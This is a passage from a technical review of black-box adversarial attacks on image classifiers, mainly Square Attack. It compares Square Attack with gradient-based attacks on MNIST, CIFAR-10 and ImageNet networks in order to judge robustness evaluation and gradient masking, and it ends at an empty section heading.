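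In their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step and at most 100 steps. At two queries per direction, the attack could use up to 1.6 million queries per image, although it stopped early once a wrong class led by a wide enough margin. They wanted the attack to be reliable and did not try to save queries.

A rough gradient is often enough to fool an undefended network. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took a single gradient step of size 0.05 on each of 1,000 ImageNet images. They used the true gradient sign for a random 20% of the input values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of all signs were correct. The network misclassified more than 60% of the images. A rough gradient probably works less well against a PGD-trained network, since a much smaller share of the allowed changes fools it.

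Ilyas and colleagues also prove that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. But they found that gradients at successive steps of an attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 and that neighbouring pixels tended to have similar gradients, so an attacker can predict part of the gradient. Their Bandits attack therefore carries its estimate over from one step to the next and estimates one value for each square tile of pixels. On Inception v3, another undefended ImageNet classifier, NES failed on 22.2% of images within 10,000 queries and Bandits failed on 4.6%. On the images that NES could break, NES needed 1,735 queries on average and Bandits needed 703.

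### Flat and rough losses

Like PGD, all of these methods can stall where the loss is flat, as the slope estimate does in the one-dimensional example. Probing more directions doesn't help if $f$ has the same value at every probe point. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore include black-box attacks based on finite differences among those that gradient masking can defeat.

A larger $\delta$ helps if some of the probes land beyond the flat region. If a filter like those in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has a threshold of 0.5 and the pixel is at 0.4, $\delta$ has to be more than 0.1.

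A wide radius also helps when the loss is rough. For example, let $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$. The function rises steadily apart from ripples 0.01 high, but its slope is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which is negative at about 47% of points, so PGD would often step the wrong way. With $\delta=0.1$, the ripples change the estimated slope by at most 0.1, so the estimate always lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Uesato and colleagues tested PGD-trained networks with SPSA for this reason. They argue that finite changes may give the attacker more information than infinitesimal ones if the loss surface is highly non-convex.

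But with a wide radius, the estimate describes the average behaviour of the loss over a large neighbourhood, so it can miss a narrow peak. Where the loss curves sharply, it can also give the wrong direction for a small step. A small $\delta$ gives a more accurate estimate in principle, but Ilyas and colleagues note that noise and limited numerical precision make it less reliable.

The right radius therefore depends on the network and the threat set. Uesato and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this is about a third of the usual $\epsilon$ on CIFAR-10 but a thirtieth on MNIST. An SPSA test on MNIST with the same setting would get past only very narrow flat regions, so its failure would be little evidence that no adversarial examples lie beyond wider ones.

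### Searching the corners of the threat set

An attacker can search without gradients by trying only the largest allowed changes. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the allowed changes form a box, and at each corner every pixel changes by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) justifies this restriction with a linear approximation of the loss, since a linear function on a box always reaches its maximum at a corner.

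They also ran PGD to convergence on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and found that most pixels had changed by the full $\epsilon$. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the best perturbations lie at corners of the box, because PGD in this norm moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, which tends to push pixels to their limits anyway. If the loss is curved, its highest point may be inside the box, which a corner search never tests.

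A CIFAR-10 threat set has $2^{3072}$ corners, or about $10^{925}$, so the attacker can't try them all. The Parsimonious attack of Moon and colleagues starts by shifting every pixel by $-\epsilon$, then looks for the set of pixels to switch to $+\epsilon$. To save queries, it switches whole blocks of pixels. On CIFAR-10, each block is 4 by 4 pixels in one colour channel, so there are 192 blocks.

1. Switch each block to $+\epsilon$ by itself and record how much the loss rises.
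2. Keep the switch that raises the loss most, then the next best, and continue while the loss still rises.
3. Switch blocks back to $-\epsilon$ wherever that raises the loss.
4. Split every block into four smaller ones and repeat.

In practice the attack goes through the blocks in batches of 64, so it can start making changes before measuring every block. After each switch, it keeps the old measurements in a ranked list and repeats only the one at the top, rather than measuring every block again. This shortcut always finds the best block if a switch becomes less valuable as others are added, a property called submodularity.

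A network's loss need not have this property, as Moon and colleagues show with a linear classifier that has two inputs. Raising one input adds 0.57 to the loss if the other is unchanged, but 1.43 if the other has already been raised. So a block can become more valuable and still stay far down the list. This seems to do limited damage in practice. On 100 images and the same PGD-trained network, greedy switching reached about the same loss as PGD, and a search that also switched blocks back did slightly better.

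*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces a simpler attack, SignHunter. It starts with a random sign for every input value, then flips all the signs, each half in turn, each quarter, and so on down to single signs, undoing any flip that lowers the loss. A full pass takes 2,047 flips on MNIST and 8,191 on CIFAR-10. If all slopes have the same size and the starting signs are correct in exactly the first half of the image, three flips are enough to correct the rest.

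Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly designed SignHunter to recover the signs of the gradient, and proved that a full pass does at least as well as FGSM if differences in the loss accurately measure its slope. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues set the size of each change to the full $\epsilon$, so every query is a corner of the threat set. With changes this large, SignHunter can jump across a flat region, but the guarantee holds only if the loss is nearly linear across the whole threat set.

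Both attacks can still get stuck if the loss rises only when pixels in several distant parts of the image change together, each in a particular direction. Switching one block then doesn't raise the loss, so the Parsimonious attack keeps no changes, and smaller blocks are even less likely to help. SignHunter makes progress only if one of its flips happens to produce the right combination.

### Square Attack step by step

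Square Attack also searches the corners, but it picks its changes at random and can place them anywhere in the image instead of on a fixed grid. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm and a $w \times w$-pixel image, it works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change every colour channel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Set the side $h$ of the next square to the whole number nearest $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$, where $p$ is the share of the image that the square should cover.
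3. Choose a random position at which the square fits inside the image.
4. For each colour channel, choose $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ at random and add it to every pixel of the square.
5. Project the result, which means clipping every value so that it is within $\epsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 1.
6. Query the network. Keep the change if the correct class's lead over the best wrong class has fallen, and discard it otherwise.
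7. Return to the second step, unless the network now misclassifies the image or the queries have run out.

The step of $2\epsilon$ keeps the search at the corners. It moves a pixel at $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$. A pixel already at $+\epsilon$ moves to $+3\epsilon$, and the projection returns it to $+\epsilon$. Each move therefore sets the whole square to a single value per channel, whatever was there before.

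The limits on pixel values change this slightly. With $\epsilon=0.3$, a black MNIST pixel alternates between 0 and 0.3 because it can't go below zero. A pixel at 0.4 alternates between 0.1 and 0.7, so one move crosses a filter threshold of 0.5.

The attack lowers $p$ during the run, much as gradient methods reduce their step size. With a budget of 10,000 iterations, it halves $p$ at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, and it rescales this schedule for other budgets. For a $28\times 28$ MNIST image and a starting value of $p=0.8$, the first square has a side of $\sqrt{0.8\times 784}\approx 25.04$, which rounds to 25 pixels. The first two halvings reduce the side to 18 and then 13 pixels.

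| From iteration | $p$ | Side $h$ | Pixels in the square | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.8 | 25 | 625 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 18 | 324 | 242 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 13 | 169 | 512 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 9 | 81 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 6 | 36 | 1,058 |
| 2,000 | 0.025 | 4 | 16 | 1,250 |
| 4,000 | 0.0125 | 3 | 9 | 1,352 |
| 6,000 | 0.00625 | 2 | 4 | 1,458 |
| 8,000 | 0.003125 | 2 | 4 | 1,458 |

MNIST images have one channel, so each position of the square allows two moves, one for each sign. A square of side 25 fits in only 16 positions, so ten iterations sample a good part of the 32 possible moves. Squares this large appear only at the beginning, and for the last 8,000 iterations the squares are at most 4 pixels wide. Even then, each pixel that changes crosses its whole allowed range.

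Andriushchenko and colleagues give two different starting values for their MNIST tests, 0.8 in the main text and 0.3 in the supplement. With 0.3, the first square would have a side of 15 pixels. Anyone reproducing their results should probably try both values.

"Square Attack: a query-efficient black-box adversarial attack via random search" describes its attack as unaffected by gradient masking because it uses no local gradient information. This is fair when the gradients are zero or noisy, but the attack still needs scores that respond to its squares. If no square it tries lowers the margin, it discards each change and tries another on the same image until a smaller square works or the query budget runs out. A restart begins from a new set of stripes.

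Whether this is a serious weakness depends on where the important pixels are. In the earlier example, the loss stays flat unless 20 pixels are all close to $+0.3$. If those pixels are next to each other, one positive square sets them all at once, and the attack will probably find that square quickly. If they were instead scattered and needed different signs, a square would be no more likely to set them correctly than a random guess.

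### Why squares of one colour

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. Their first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in its window. If an attacker changes pixels by at most $\epsilon$, the filter's output at one position can change by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on the changed pixels. The largest possible change requires changing every pixel in the window.

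An attacker who may change only a fixed number of pixels should therefore arrange them to contain as many complete windows as possible. A rectangle of $a$ by $b$ pixels contains $(a-s+1)(b-s+1)$ windows of side $s$. For 36 pixels and a filter of side 3, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 windows, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14 and a 3 by 12 rectangle contains 10. A 2 by 18 strip contains none, and 36 scattered pixels usually contain none either. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that shapes as close as possible to a square contain the most windows.

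This argument concerns an upper limit on the first layer's response. A square of one colour reaches that limit when all of a filter's weights have the same sign, but not for every filter. A filter that detects edges has positive and negative weights that sum to zero, so it responds only to the square's borders and not to the uniform change inside.

The attack uses one sign per channel because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, as Ilyas and colleagues found. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 for every pixel in a square of side $h$. If all the pixels move by $2\epsilon$ in the same direction, the loss changes by $2\epsilon h^2$. If each pixel has its own random sign, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is on the order of $2\epsilon h$. For $h=13$, the uniform move has about 13 times the effect. Half the time it changes the loss in the wrong direction, and the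 attack discards it.

### How much the design matters

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on a normally trained ResNet-50. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with $\epsilon=0.05$ and a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Pixels changed at each step | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | one per pixel and channel | stripes | 401 | 48 |
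| scattered | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | one per pixel and channel | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per channel | uniformly random | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

The full attack averaged 73 queries, compared with 401 for scattered pixels with independent signs. Most of the gain comes from grouping the changed pixels. Squares did only moderately better than rectangles of random proportions, which suggests that a compact shape matters more than an exact square. With horizontal stripes, the attack averaged 83 queries, so stripe direction makes little difference.

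The starting value of $p$ was not critical either. With values from 0.0125 to 0.4, attacks averaged fewer than 140 queries and all succeeded.

However, this network is undefended, and all six variants in the table broke every image. The ablation therefore measures how quickly they find adversarial examples that are easy to find. It doesn't show which variant would find the most on a PGD-trained network, where many images have few adversarial examples or none and the search may depend more on the small squares late in the schedule.

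The same limitation applies to the comparison with other attacks. On an undefended Inception v3, with the same $\epsilon$ and query limit, Bandits averaged 957 queries over its successful attacks and had a failure rate of 3.4%. The corresponding figures were 722 and 1.5% for the Parsimonious attack, 471 and 1.0% for SignHunter, and 197 and 0.3% for Square Attack. The Bandits results are better than those its inventors reported, partly because Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected an error in its code.

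Gradient estimation can compete with Square Attack if the attacker has access to other networks' gradients. Tashiro, Song and Ermon, in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, took their probe directions from the gradients of four surrogate networks instead of drawing them at random. On an undefended ResNet-50 in the $\ell_2$ norm, their attack needed 144 queries on average, while Square Attack needed 647. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Square Attack needed slightly fewer queries, 60 compared with 78. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that a better gradient estimate is less useful in the $\ell_\infty$ norm because the attack uses only its signs.

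## Controlled tests and a public contest on MNIST

In theory, Square Attack can cross flat regions where PGD stalls. The best evidence that this helps on a real PGD-trained network comes from one MNIST classifier, which researchers attacked in a public contest for almost five years. Square Attack beat ordinary PGD on that network, even when PGD had 50 restarts, but it did slightly worse than the best white-box attacks.

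### The challenge and its white-box leaderboard

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), the group behind the standard PGD training settings, also ran the contest. They trained an MNIST network with PGD at $\epsilon=0.3$, published the code and architecture, and kept the weights secret until October 2017. Until then entrants had to use transfer attacks, the best of which reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. In November 2017 the organisers opened a second leaderboard for attacks with full access to the weights, and they accepted entries until May 2022.

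Each entrant submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images. The organisers checked that every copy lay within the threat set and counted how many the network still classified correctly. All scores are therefore for the same network, images and threat set, and a difference of 0.01 percentage points corresponds to one image. The organisers did not limit computing time, and they accepted gradient-free attacks on the white-box leaderboard.

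| Attack | Submitted | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, cross-entropy | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| The same PGD with 50 random restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| First-order attack on a logit difference, with the best target class | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| First-order attack with quantized gradients | October 2019 | 88.32% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
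| PGD with diversified starts | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Square Attack broke 137 more images than PGD with 50 restarts on Mądry and colleagues' own network, although they had expected attackers without gradients to do worse than PGD.

A month after Square Attack, Yusuke Tashiro submitted a version of PGD that broke 12 more images than Square Attack had. It still follows gradients, but it chooses starting points that produce varied outputs from the network instead of drawing them uniformly from the threat set, as ordinary PGD does. Tashiro's attack broke 149 more images than ordinary restarted PGD, and Square Attack broke 137 more, so better starting points helped at least as much as giving up gradients. Guided Local Attack, which left the network with the lowest accuracy on the leaderboard, broke 25 more images than Square Attack.

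The choice of loss explains little of the gap. PGD with the margin loss left accuracy at 93.04% after one run and 89.71% after 50 restarts, making it slightly weaker than PGD with cross-entropy. Restarts mattered much more, breaking 290 images that a single cross-entropy run had missed. Choosing the target class well also helped. The May 2018 attack did this and broke 77 more images than PGD with restarts.

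Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Square Attack beat the attack with quantized gradients by seven images, but Square Attack is randomized, so another set of runs could change the count slightly. The scores also can't be compared exactly with those Mądry and colleagues published, where PGD with only 20 restarts left 89.3% accuracy. Their published network had 98.8% accuracy on unaltered images and the challenge network has 98.53%, so the two probably come from separate training runs.

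Gradient-free attacks do not always beat gradient-based ones here. Andriushchenko and colleagues report 91.47% for SignHunter on the same network. SignHunter also jumps between corners of the threat set, but it beat only a single run of PGD and did worse than PGD with restarts.

### How much computation the attacks used

Andriushchenko and colleagues obtained the score of 88.25% by running Square Attack 50 times on each image, with up to 20,000 queries per run, so they evaluated the network a million times for each image that survived every run. The restarted PGD attack took 5,000 gradient steps per image. If each step takes as much computation as three evaluations, PGD used the equivalent of 15,000 evaluations per image, and Square Attack used up to 67 times as many.

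PGD is unlikely to have lost only because it stopped sooner. Croce and Hein ran Square Attack once on the challenge network, with 5,000 queries, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 88.56%. It broke 106 more images than restarted PGD, using as many queries as PGD used gradient steps, and each query takes less computation than a gradient step.

Croce and Hein did not tune this run for its short budget. They started with squares covering 80% of the image and kept the size schedule meant for 10,000 queries, so the squares were still 3 pixels wide when the run ended. The full attack, with up to 200 times as many queries, broke only 31 more images, so more restarts of Square Attack would probably lower the figure only slightly.

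### The same comparison on nine networks

Croce and Hein also tested eight other published MNIST networks at $\epsilon=0.3$, so their results don't rely on a single network that could be a special case. Most of the eight were not trained with plain PGD. One comes from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Jang and colleagues trained theirs against a second network that learns to generate attacks. Wong and colleagues used a fast form of adversarial training, and Ding and colleagues trained theirs to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary. Atzmon and colleagues used a method that controls the shape of that boundary. Gowal and colleagues, and Huan Zhang and colleagues, trained networks whose robustness can be proved.

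The table leaves out the ninth network, on which targeted Auto-PGD already reduced accuracy to zero. All figures are percentages of the full test set. Square Attack had one run of 5,000 queries per image, targeted Auto-PGD had 900 gradient steps, and untargeted Auto-PGD had 500 steps over five restarts. Both versions of Auto-PGD used the DLR loss.

| Network | No attack | Targeted Auto-PGD | Untargeted Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
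|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.48 | 93.58 | 93.96 | 92.97 |
| Huan Zhang's group | 98.38 | 94.88 | 94.77 | 93.97 |
| Gowal | 98.34 | 93.93 | 93.84 | 92.88 |
| Madry (the challenge network) | 98.53 | 90.57 | 89.75 | 88.56 |
| Ding | 98.95 | 94.62 | 94.03 | 91.42 |
| Wong | 98.50 | 86.34 | 85.39 | 83.07 |
| Atzmon | 99.35 | 94.16 | 94.54 | 90.86 |
| Jang | 98.47 | 93.56 | 92.15 | 88.00 |

Square Attack left the lowest accuracy on all eight networks. Its lead over the better of the two Auto-PGD results ranges from 0.61 points on TRADES to 4.15 points on Jang's network. Auto-PGD had a smaller budget, since its 900 gradient steps take less computation than Square Attack's 5,000 evaluations. On the challenge network, however, even 5,000 steps of restarted PGD left higher accuracy than Square Attack did.

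The difference is large enough to change the networks' ranking. Jang's network seems 2.99 points more robust than the challenge network under targeted Auto-PGD, but is 0.56 points less robust under Square Attack. Atzmon's network also ranks slightly above TRADES under targeted Auto-PGD, but 2.11 points below it under Square Attack. A researcher who compared these defences using only gradient attacks would have misjudged which was better.

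AutoAttack's results also show that Square Attack's random search broke nearly every image that the gradient attacks broke. The full ensemble left the challenge network with 88.50% accuracy, compared with 88.56% for Square Attack alone, so the three gradient attacks together broke only six images that Square Attack had missed. Targeted Auto-PGD broke 796 of the correctly classified images, and Square Attack broke at least 790 of those, as well as more than 200 others. On the other networks in the table, the gradient attacks added no more than 16 images to Square Attack's total.

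### A network with a proven bound

Two attacks can give similar results and still both be far from the true robust accuracy. Huan Zhang's network allows a check because its robust accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32%. Square Attack alone reduced its accuracy to 93.97%, so the attack overstates the network's true robust accuracy by at most 0.65 points.

Targeted Auto-PGD left 94.88% of the images correctly classified. At most 93.97% are robust, so this figure is at least 0.91 points too high, and at most 1.56. At least 91 of the images that survived the attack therefore have adversarial examples. Targeted FAB, another gradient attack in AutoAttack, left 96.84%, which is at least 2.87 points too high.

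This reassuring result is the only one on MNIST here with an upper bound on how much Square Attack can have missed. But Huan Zhang's group trained the network to be provably robust, which may also make it easier to attack reliably. The two networks trained for provable robustness show some of the smallest gaps between Square Attack and Auto-PGD in the table. Square Attack might therefore overstate robustness by more than 0.65 points on a network trained only with PGD.

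### How threshold filters could stop PGD

The first layer of the challenge network may explain why PGD misses adversarial examples. It has only three working filters, the threshold filters that output zero until a pixel is bright enough. In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues report the same pattern in the challenge's public PGD-trained network but not in a normally trained one.

Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and the filters provide real robustness wherever a black pixel can't reach the threshold. PGD can fail on grey pixels at the edge of a pen stroke, such as a pixel at 0.4 with a threshold of 0.5, because it can't move them if all three filters are inactive there. Max-pooling after the first layer makes gradients scarcer still. It keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, so each filter passes back a gradient for at most a quarter of its positions at a time.

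A random start puts such a pixel above the threshold one time in three. If an adversarial example needs three such pixels above the threshold, one start in 27 is suitable, and all 50 restarts miss about 15% of the time. If it needs five, one start in 243 is suitable, and all 50 miss about 81% of the time. This calculation describes a bad case, in which no other filter supplies a gradient. It shows why restarts can help a great deal and still leave some images unbroken.

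A pixel can also get stuck during a PGD run. If lowering the pixel raises the loss at first, PGD may lower it below the last threshold, where it has no gradient. The pixel then stays there even if later changes elsewhere mean that raising it would increase the loss. Square Attack avoids this because a square can raise the pixel to its highest allowed value in one move, along with its neighbours on the same stroke.

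Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Fifty restarts broke 290 images that a single run had missed, as one would expect if success depends on where a run begins. Croce and Hein found that PGD without momentum reached much lower losses on MNIST than PGD with momentum. In their version with momentum, a pixel that loses its gradient still moves by a quarter of its previous move, then by a quarter of that, which could carry it across a narrow flat region. Momentum can help for other reasons, so the momentum result is weak support.

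One experiment shows that thresholds alone do not stop PGD. When Mądry and colleagues tried to build the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. In their appendix, they present the filters as a source of robustness and do not connect them with failures of PGD. A more direct test would be to replace the zero gradient of the inactive filters with a small positive one during the attack, without changing the network's predictions, and check whether PGD then succeeds on the images where Square Attack does.

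### An attack that solves one linear region at a time

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) describes another attack on the challenge network, which uses the weights but not gradient ascent on the loss. The attack relies on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, and as long as none switches, every class score is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The ReLUs therefore divide the input space into a huge number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula for the scores.

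Within a single region, it is easy to find the smallest change that makes a wrong class's score equal to the correct class's. For the Euclidean norm this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that has no misleading local optima. Solving it in every region would give the smallest adversarial change exactly, but there are far too many regions, so the attack picks them at random:

1. Take the training image closest to the target image among those that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class.
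2. Search along the straight line between the two images for the misclassified point closest to the target image.
3. Pick a random point near the best adversarial example so far, usually on the side facing the target image.
4. Work out which region contains the new point, and skip it if the attack has already checked that region.
5. Solve the quadratic program there and keep the result if it is closer to the target image.
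6. Return to the third step until the attack has tried 500 regions.

On MNIST, Croce and colleagues repeated this for the five most likely wrong classes. They call the attack gradient-free because it does not follow the gradient of a loss, although solving the quadratic program uses the network's derivatives within each region. The search needs no step size. It starts among misclassified images and moves towards the original image, so a flat loss around the original, which would stop PGD, does not stop it.

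Croce and colleagues tested the linear-region attack on the first 500 MNIST test images, allowing changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2.0. On the challenge network, PGD with 10,000 restarts left 53.6% accuracy and the linear-region attack left 3.2%. They also trained a network of the same design with PGD in the Euclidean norm. On that network, PGD left 67.2% accuracy and the linear-region attack left 68.0%. PGD's failure on the challenge network therefore has something to do with how that network was trained.

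This does not directly check the leaderboard, because a change of Euclidean length 2.0 can alter a few pixels by much more than 0.3 and so cross thresholds that are out of reach in the contest. The method would also work in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where each region gives a linear program, but Croce and colleagues developed their fast solver only for the Euclidean norm. Their result shows that this network's gradients can mislead PGD badly under the Euclidean threat set. The leaderboard is better evidence of how much the gradients mislead PGD under the threat set the network was trained for.

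### Whether the gap amounts to masking

Most test images may have no adversarial example, so a gap of one or two points between attacks is a larger share of the images that can be broken than of all test images. The challenge network classifies 9,853 images correctly when they are unaltered and 8,800 after Guided Local Attack. At least 1,053 correctly classified images therefore have an adversarial example, assuming that entrants did not alter the images that were already misclassified. The next table gives the number of images that each attack broke and compares it with 1,053.

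| Attack on the challenge network | Uses gradients | Images broken | Relative to 1,053 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | yes | 601 | 57% |
| SignHunter | no | 706 | 67% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | yes | 796 | 76% |
| PGD, 50 restarts | yes | 891 | 85% |
| Square Attack, one run | no | 997 | 95% |
| Square Attack, 50 runs | no | 1,028 | 98% |
| PGD with diversified starts | yes | 1,040 | 99% |

On this measure, a single run of PGD misses more than two fifths of the images known to be vulnerable, and 50 restarts still miss about 15%. This fits the definition of gradient masking, since PGD followed the gradients and did not find adversarial examples that exist. But PGD with diversified starts, which uses gradients of the same network, broke more images than Square Attack did. How well the gradients guide an attack seems to depend on where it starts.

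Two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list are also absent. A single gradient step is much weaker than many steps, since FGSM leaves 96.36% accuracy and 100-step PGD leaves 92.52%. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network's accuracy under PGD drops sharply once $\epsilon$ goes a little above 0.3, so PGD succeeds more often when larger changes are allowed. A severely masked network would probably fail at least one of these checks. The challenge network passes both even though ordinary PGD overstates its robustness, so passing them does not rule out this milder masking.

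The evidence for gradient masking is stronger for Jang's network. Targeted Auto-PGD broke 491 of its correctly classified images and untargeted Auto-PGD with five restarts broke 632, while one run of Square Attack broke 1,047. The gap might narrow with 50 PGD restarts or diversified starts, as it did on the challenge network. Without such a test, it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from misleading gradients and how much from too few gradient steps.

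The challenge network kept most of its measured robustness under all these attacks. The lowest score on the board is 88.00%, which is 1.62 points below the score under restarted PGD. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM alone reduced a normally trained network of the same design to 6.4%. Gains from later attacks also shrank, and the lowest score fell by only 0.85 points between May 2018 and August 2021.

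Even so, 88.00% is only an upper bound. Nobody has proved that the surviving images are robust, and Madry and colleagues scored each entry separately, so another entry may have succeeded on an image that survived Guided Local Attack. Combining the submissions image by image would give a bound at least as low, though the overlap between Square Attack and the gradient attacks in AutoAttack suggests it would not be much lower.

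## Controlled tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Square Attack does much worse on photographs than on MNIST. Croce and Hein ran the same four attacks on networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's, in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Targeted Auto-PGD beat Square Attack on every standard adversarially trained network they tested.

### The same attacks on photographs

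In the table below, Madry's network was trained with plain PGD. Carmon's group added unlabelled images to the training data, Hendrycks's group started from a network already trained on other images, and Rice's group stopped training early to avoid overfitting. Engstrom's networks come from a public software library. All figures are percentages of 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

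| Network | Threat set | No attack | Targeted Auto-PGD | Square Attack | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 87.14 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 89.69 | 59.54 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.031 | 84.92 | 53.10 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Hendrycks, CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 59.23 | 28.48 | 34.26 | 28.42 |
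| Rice, CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.83 | 18.98 | 23.57 | 18.95 |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 63.4 | 27.7 | 46.8 | 27.6 |
| Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 90.83 | 69.24 | 80.92 | 69.24 |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 3 | 55.3 | 28.3 | 46.6 | 28.3 |

Square Attack left the networks with between 4.59 and 19.1 points more accuracy than targeted Auto-PGD did, even though it was allowed more computation. If a gradient step again counts as three evaluations of the network, targeted Auto-PGD used the equivalent of 2,700 evaluations per image and Square Attack used up to 5,000. A single 100-step run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, equivalent to about 300 evaluations, left Madry's network with 44.75% accuracy, compared with 53.10% for Square Attack.

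Targeted Auto-PGD tries nine wrong classes in turn, while Square Attack accepts any wrong class, so the untargeted version of Auto-PGD is arguably a fairer comparison. It is still clearly stronger than Square Attack, leaving robust accuracy of 46.03% on Madry's network and 32.0% on Engstrom's ImageNet network in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The closest result in the table is for Hendrycks's CIFAR-100 network, where Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left 33.02%, 1.24 points less than Square Attack did.

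A black-box attack can appear stronger than gradient attacks when it is compared with a weak one. Rice's group had reported 28.1% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-100 network, and Square Attack reduced it to 23.57%. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced it further, to 20.57%, so the gradients were usable and the original evaluation was probably too weak. Without the Auto-PGD result, the gap between the first two figures could have been mistaken for a sign of masked gradients.

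### Images that only Square Attack breaks

Square Attack may still break some images that targeted Auto-PGD misses, but no more than the difference between the ensemble's result and targeted Auto-PGD's. That difference covers all the images that the other three attacks added.

On Madry's CIFAR-10 network the difference is 0.24 points, or 24 images. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and targeted FAB may account for some or all of these, so Square Attack added between 0 and 24. Square Attack broke 3,404 images in total, so targeted Auto-PGD also broke at least 3,380 of them.

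| Network | Broken by the ensemble | Broken by Square Attack | Square Attack's share | Most it can add to targeted Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 4,310 | 3,404 | 79% | 24 |
| Carmon, CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 3,016 | 2,306 | 76% | 1 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 3,184 | 2,549 | 80% | 2 |
| Hendrycks, CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 3,081 | 2,497 | 81% | 6 |
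| Rice, CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 3,488 | 3,026 | 87% | 3 |
| Engstrom, ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 358 | 166 | 46% | 1 |
| Engstrom, CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 2,159 | 991 | 46% | 0 |
| Engstrom, ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 270 | 87 | 32% | 0 |

On the MNIST challenge network, Square Attack broke 99% of the images that the ensemble broke, and targeted Auto-PGD broke 79%. On Madry's CIFAR-10 network, targeted Auto-PGD broke 99% and Square Attack broke 79%. In the $\ell_2$ norm, Croce and Hein tested five CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network. On all six, the ensemble's result equals that of targeted Auto-PGD alone, so Square Attack added nothing.

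### Slow search or robust image

Square Attack failed on some images that do have adversarial examples. Of the 5,310 images that survived it on Madry's network, the gradient attacks broke 906, or 17%. On Engstrom's ImageNet network in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, they broke 192 of the 468 survivors, or 41%. Using Square Attack alone would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 9 percentage points on Madry's network and 19 on Engstrom's.

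It is less clear whether Square Attack would break those 906 images with more queries. One could test this by giving it a million queries per image, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did on MNIST, and counting how many of the 906 it breaks. The extra queries gained little on MNIST, but the first run there had already broken nearly all the images known to be vulnerable. On a CIFAR-10 defence with misleading gradients, 30 restarts lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, so a single run of 5,000 queries can miss many images that the attack would break with restarts.

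*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* provides some evidence about larger query budgets. Its SPSA test, which used more queries in a single step than Square Attack used in its whole run, left 64.9% accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network from the same paper, on which Square Attack left 66.37% accuracy and targeted Auto-PGD left 56.27%. If the two tests used the same network and comparable images, SPSA's much larger budget left accuracy about 1.5 points lower than Square Attack did, but still more than 8 points higher than Auto-PGD did. SPSA searches differently from Square Attack, so this is only a rough guide to what Square Attack would do with more queries.

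### Why Square Attack falls behind

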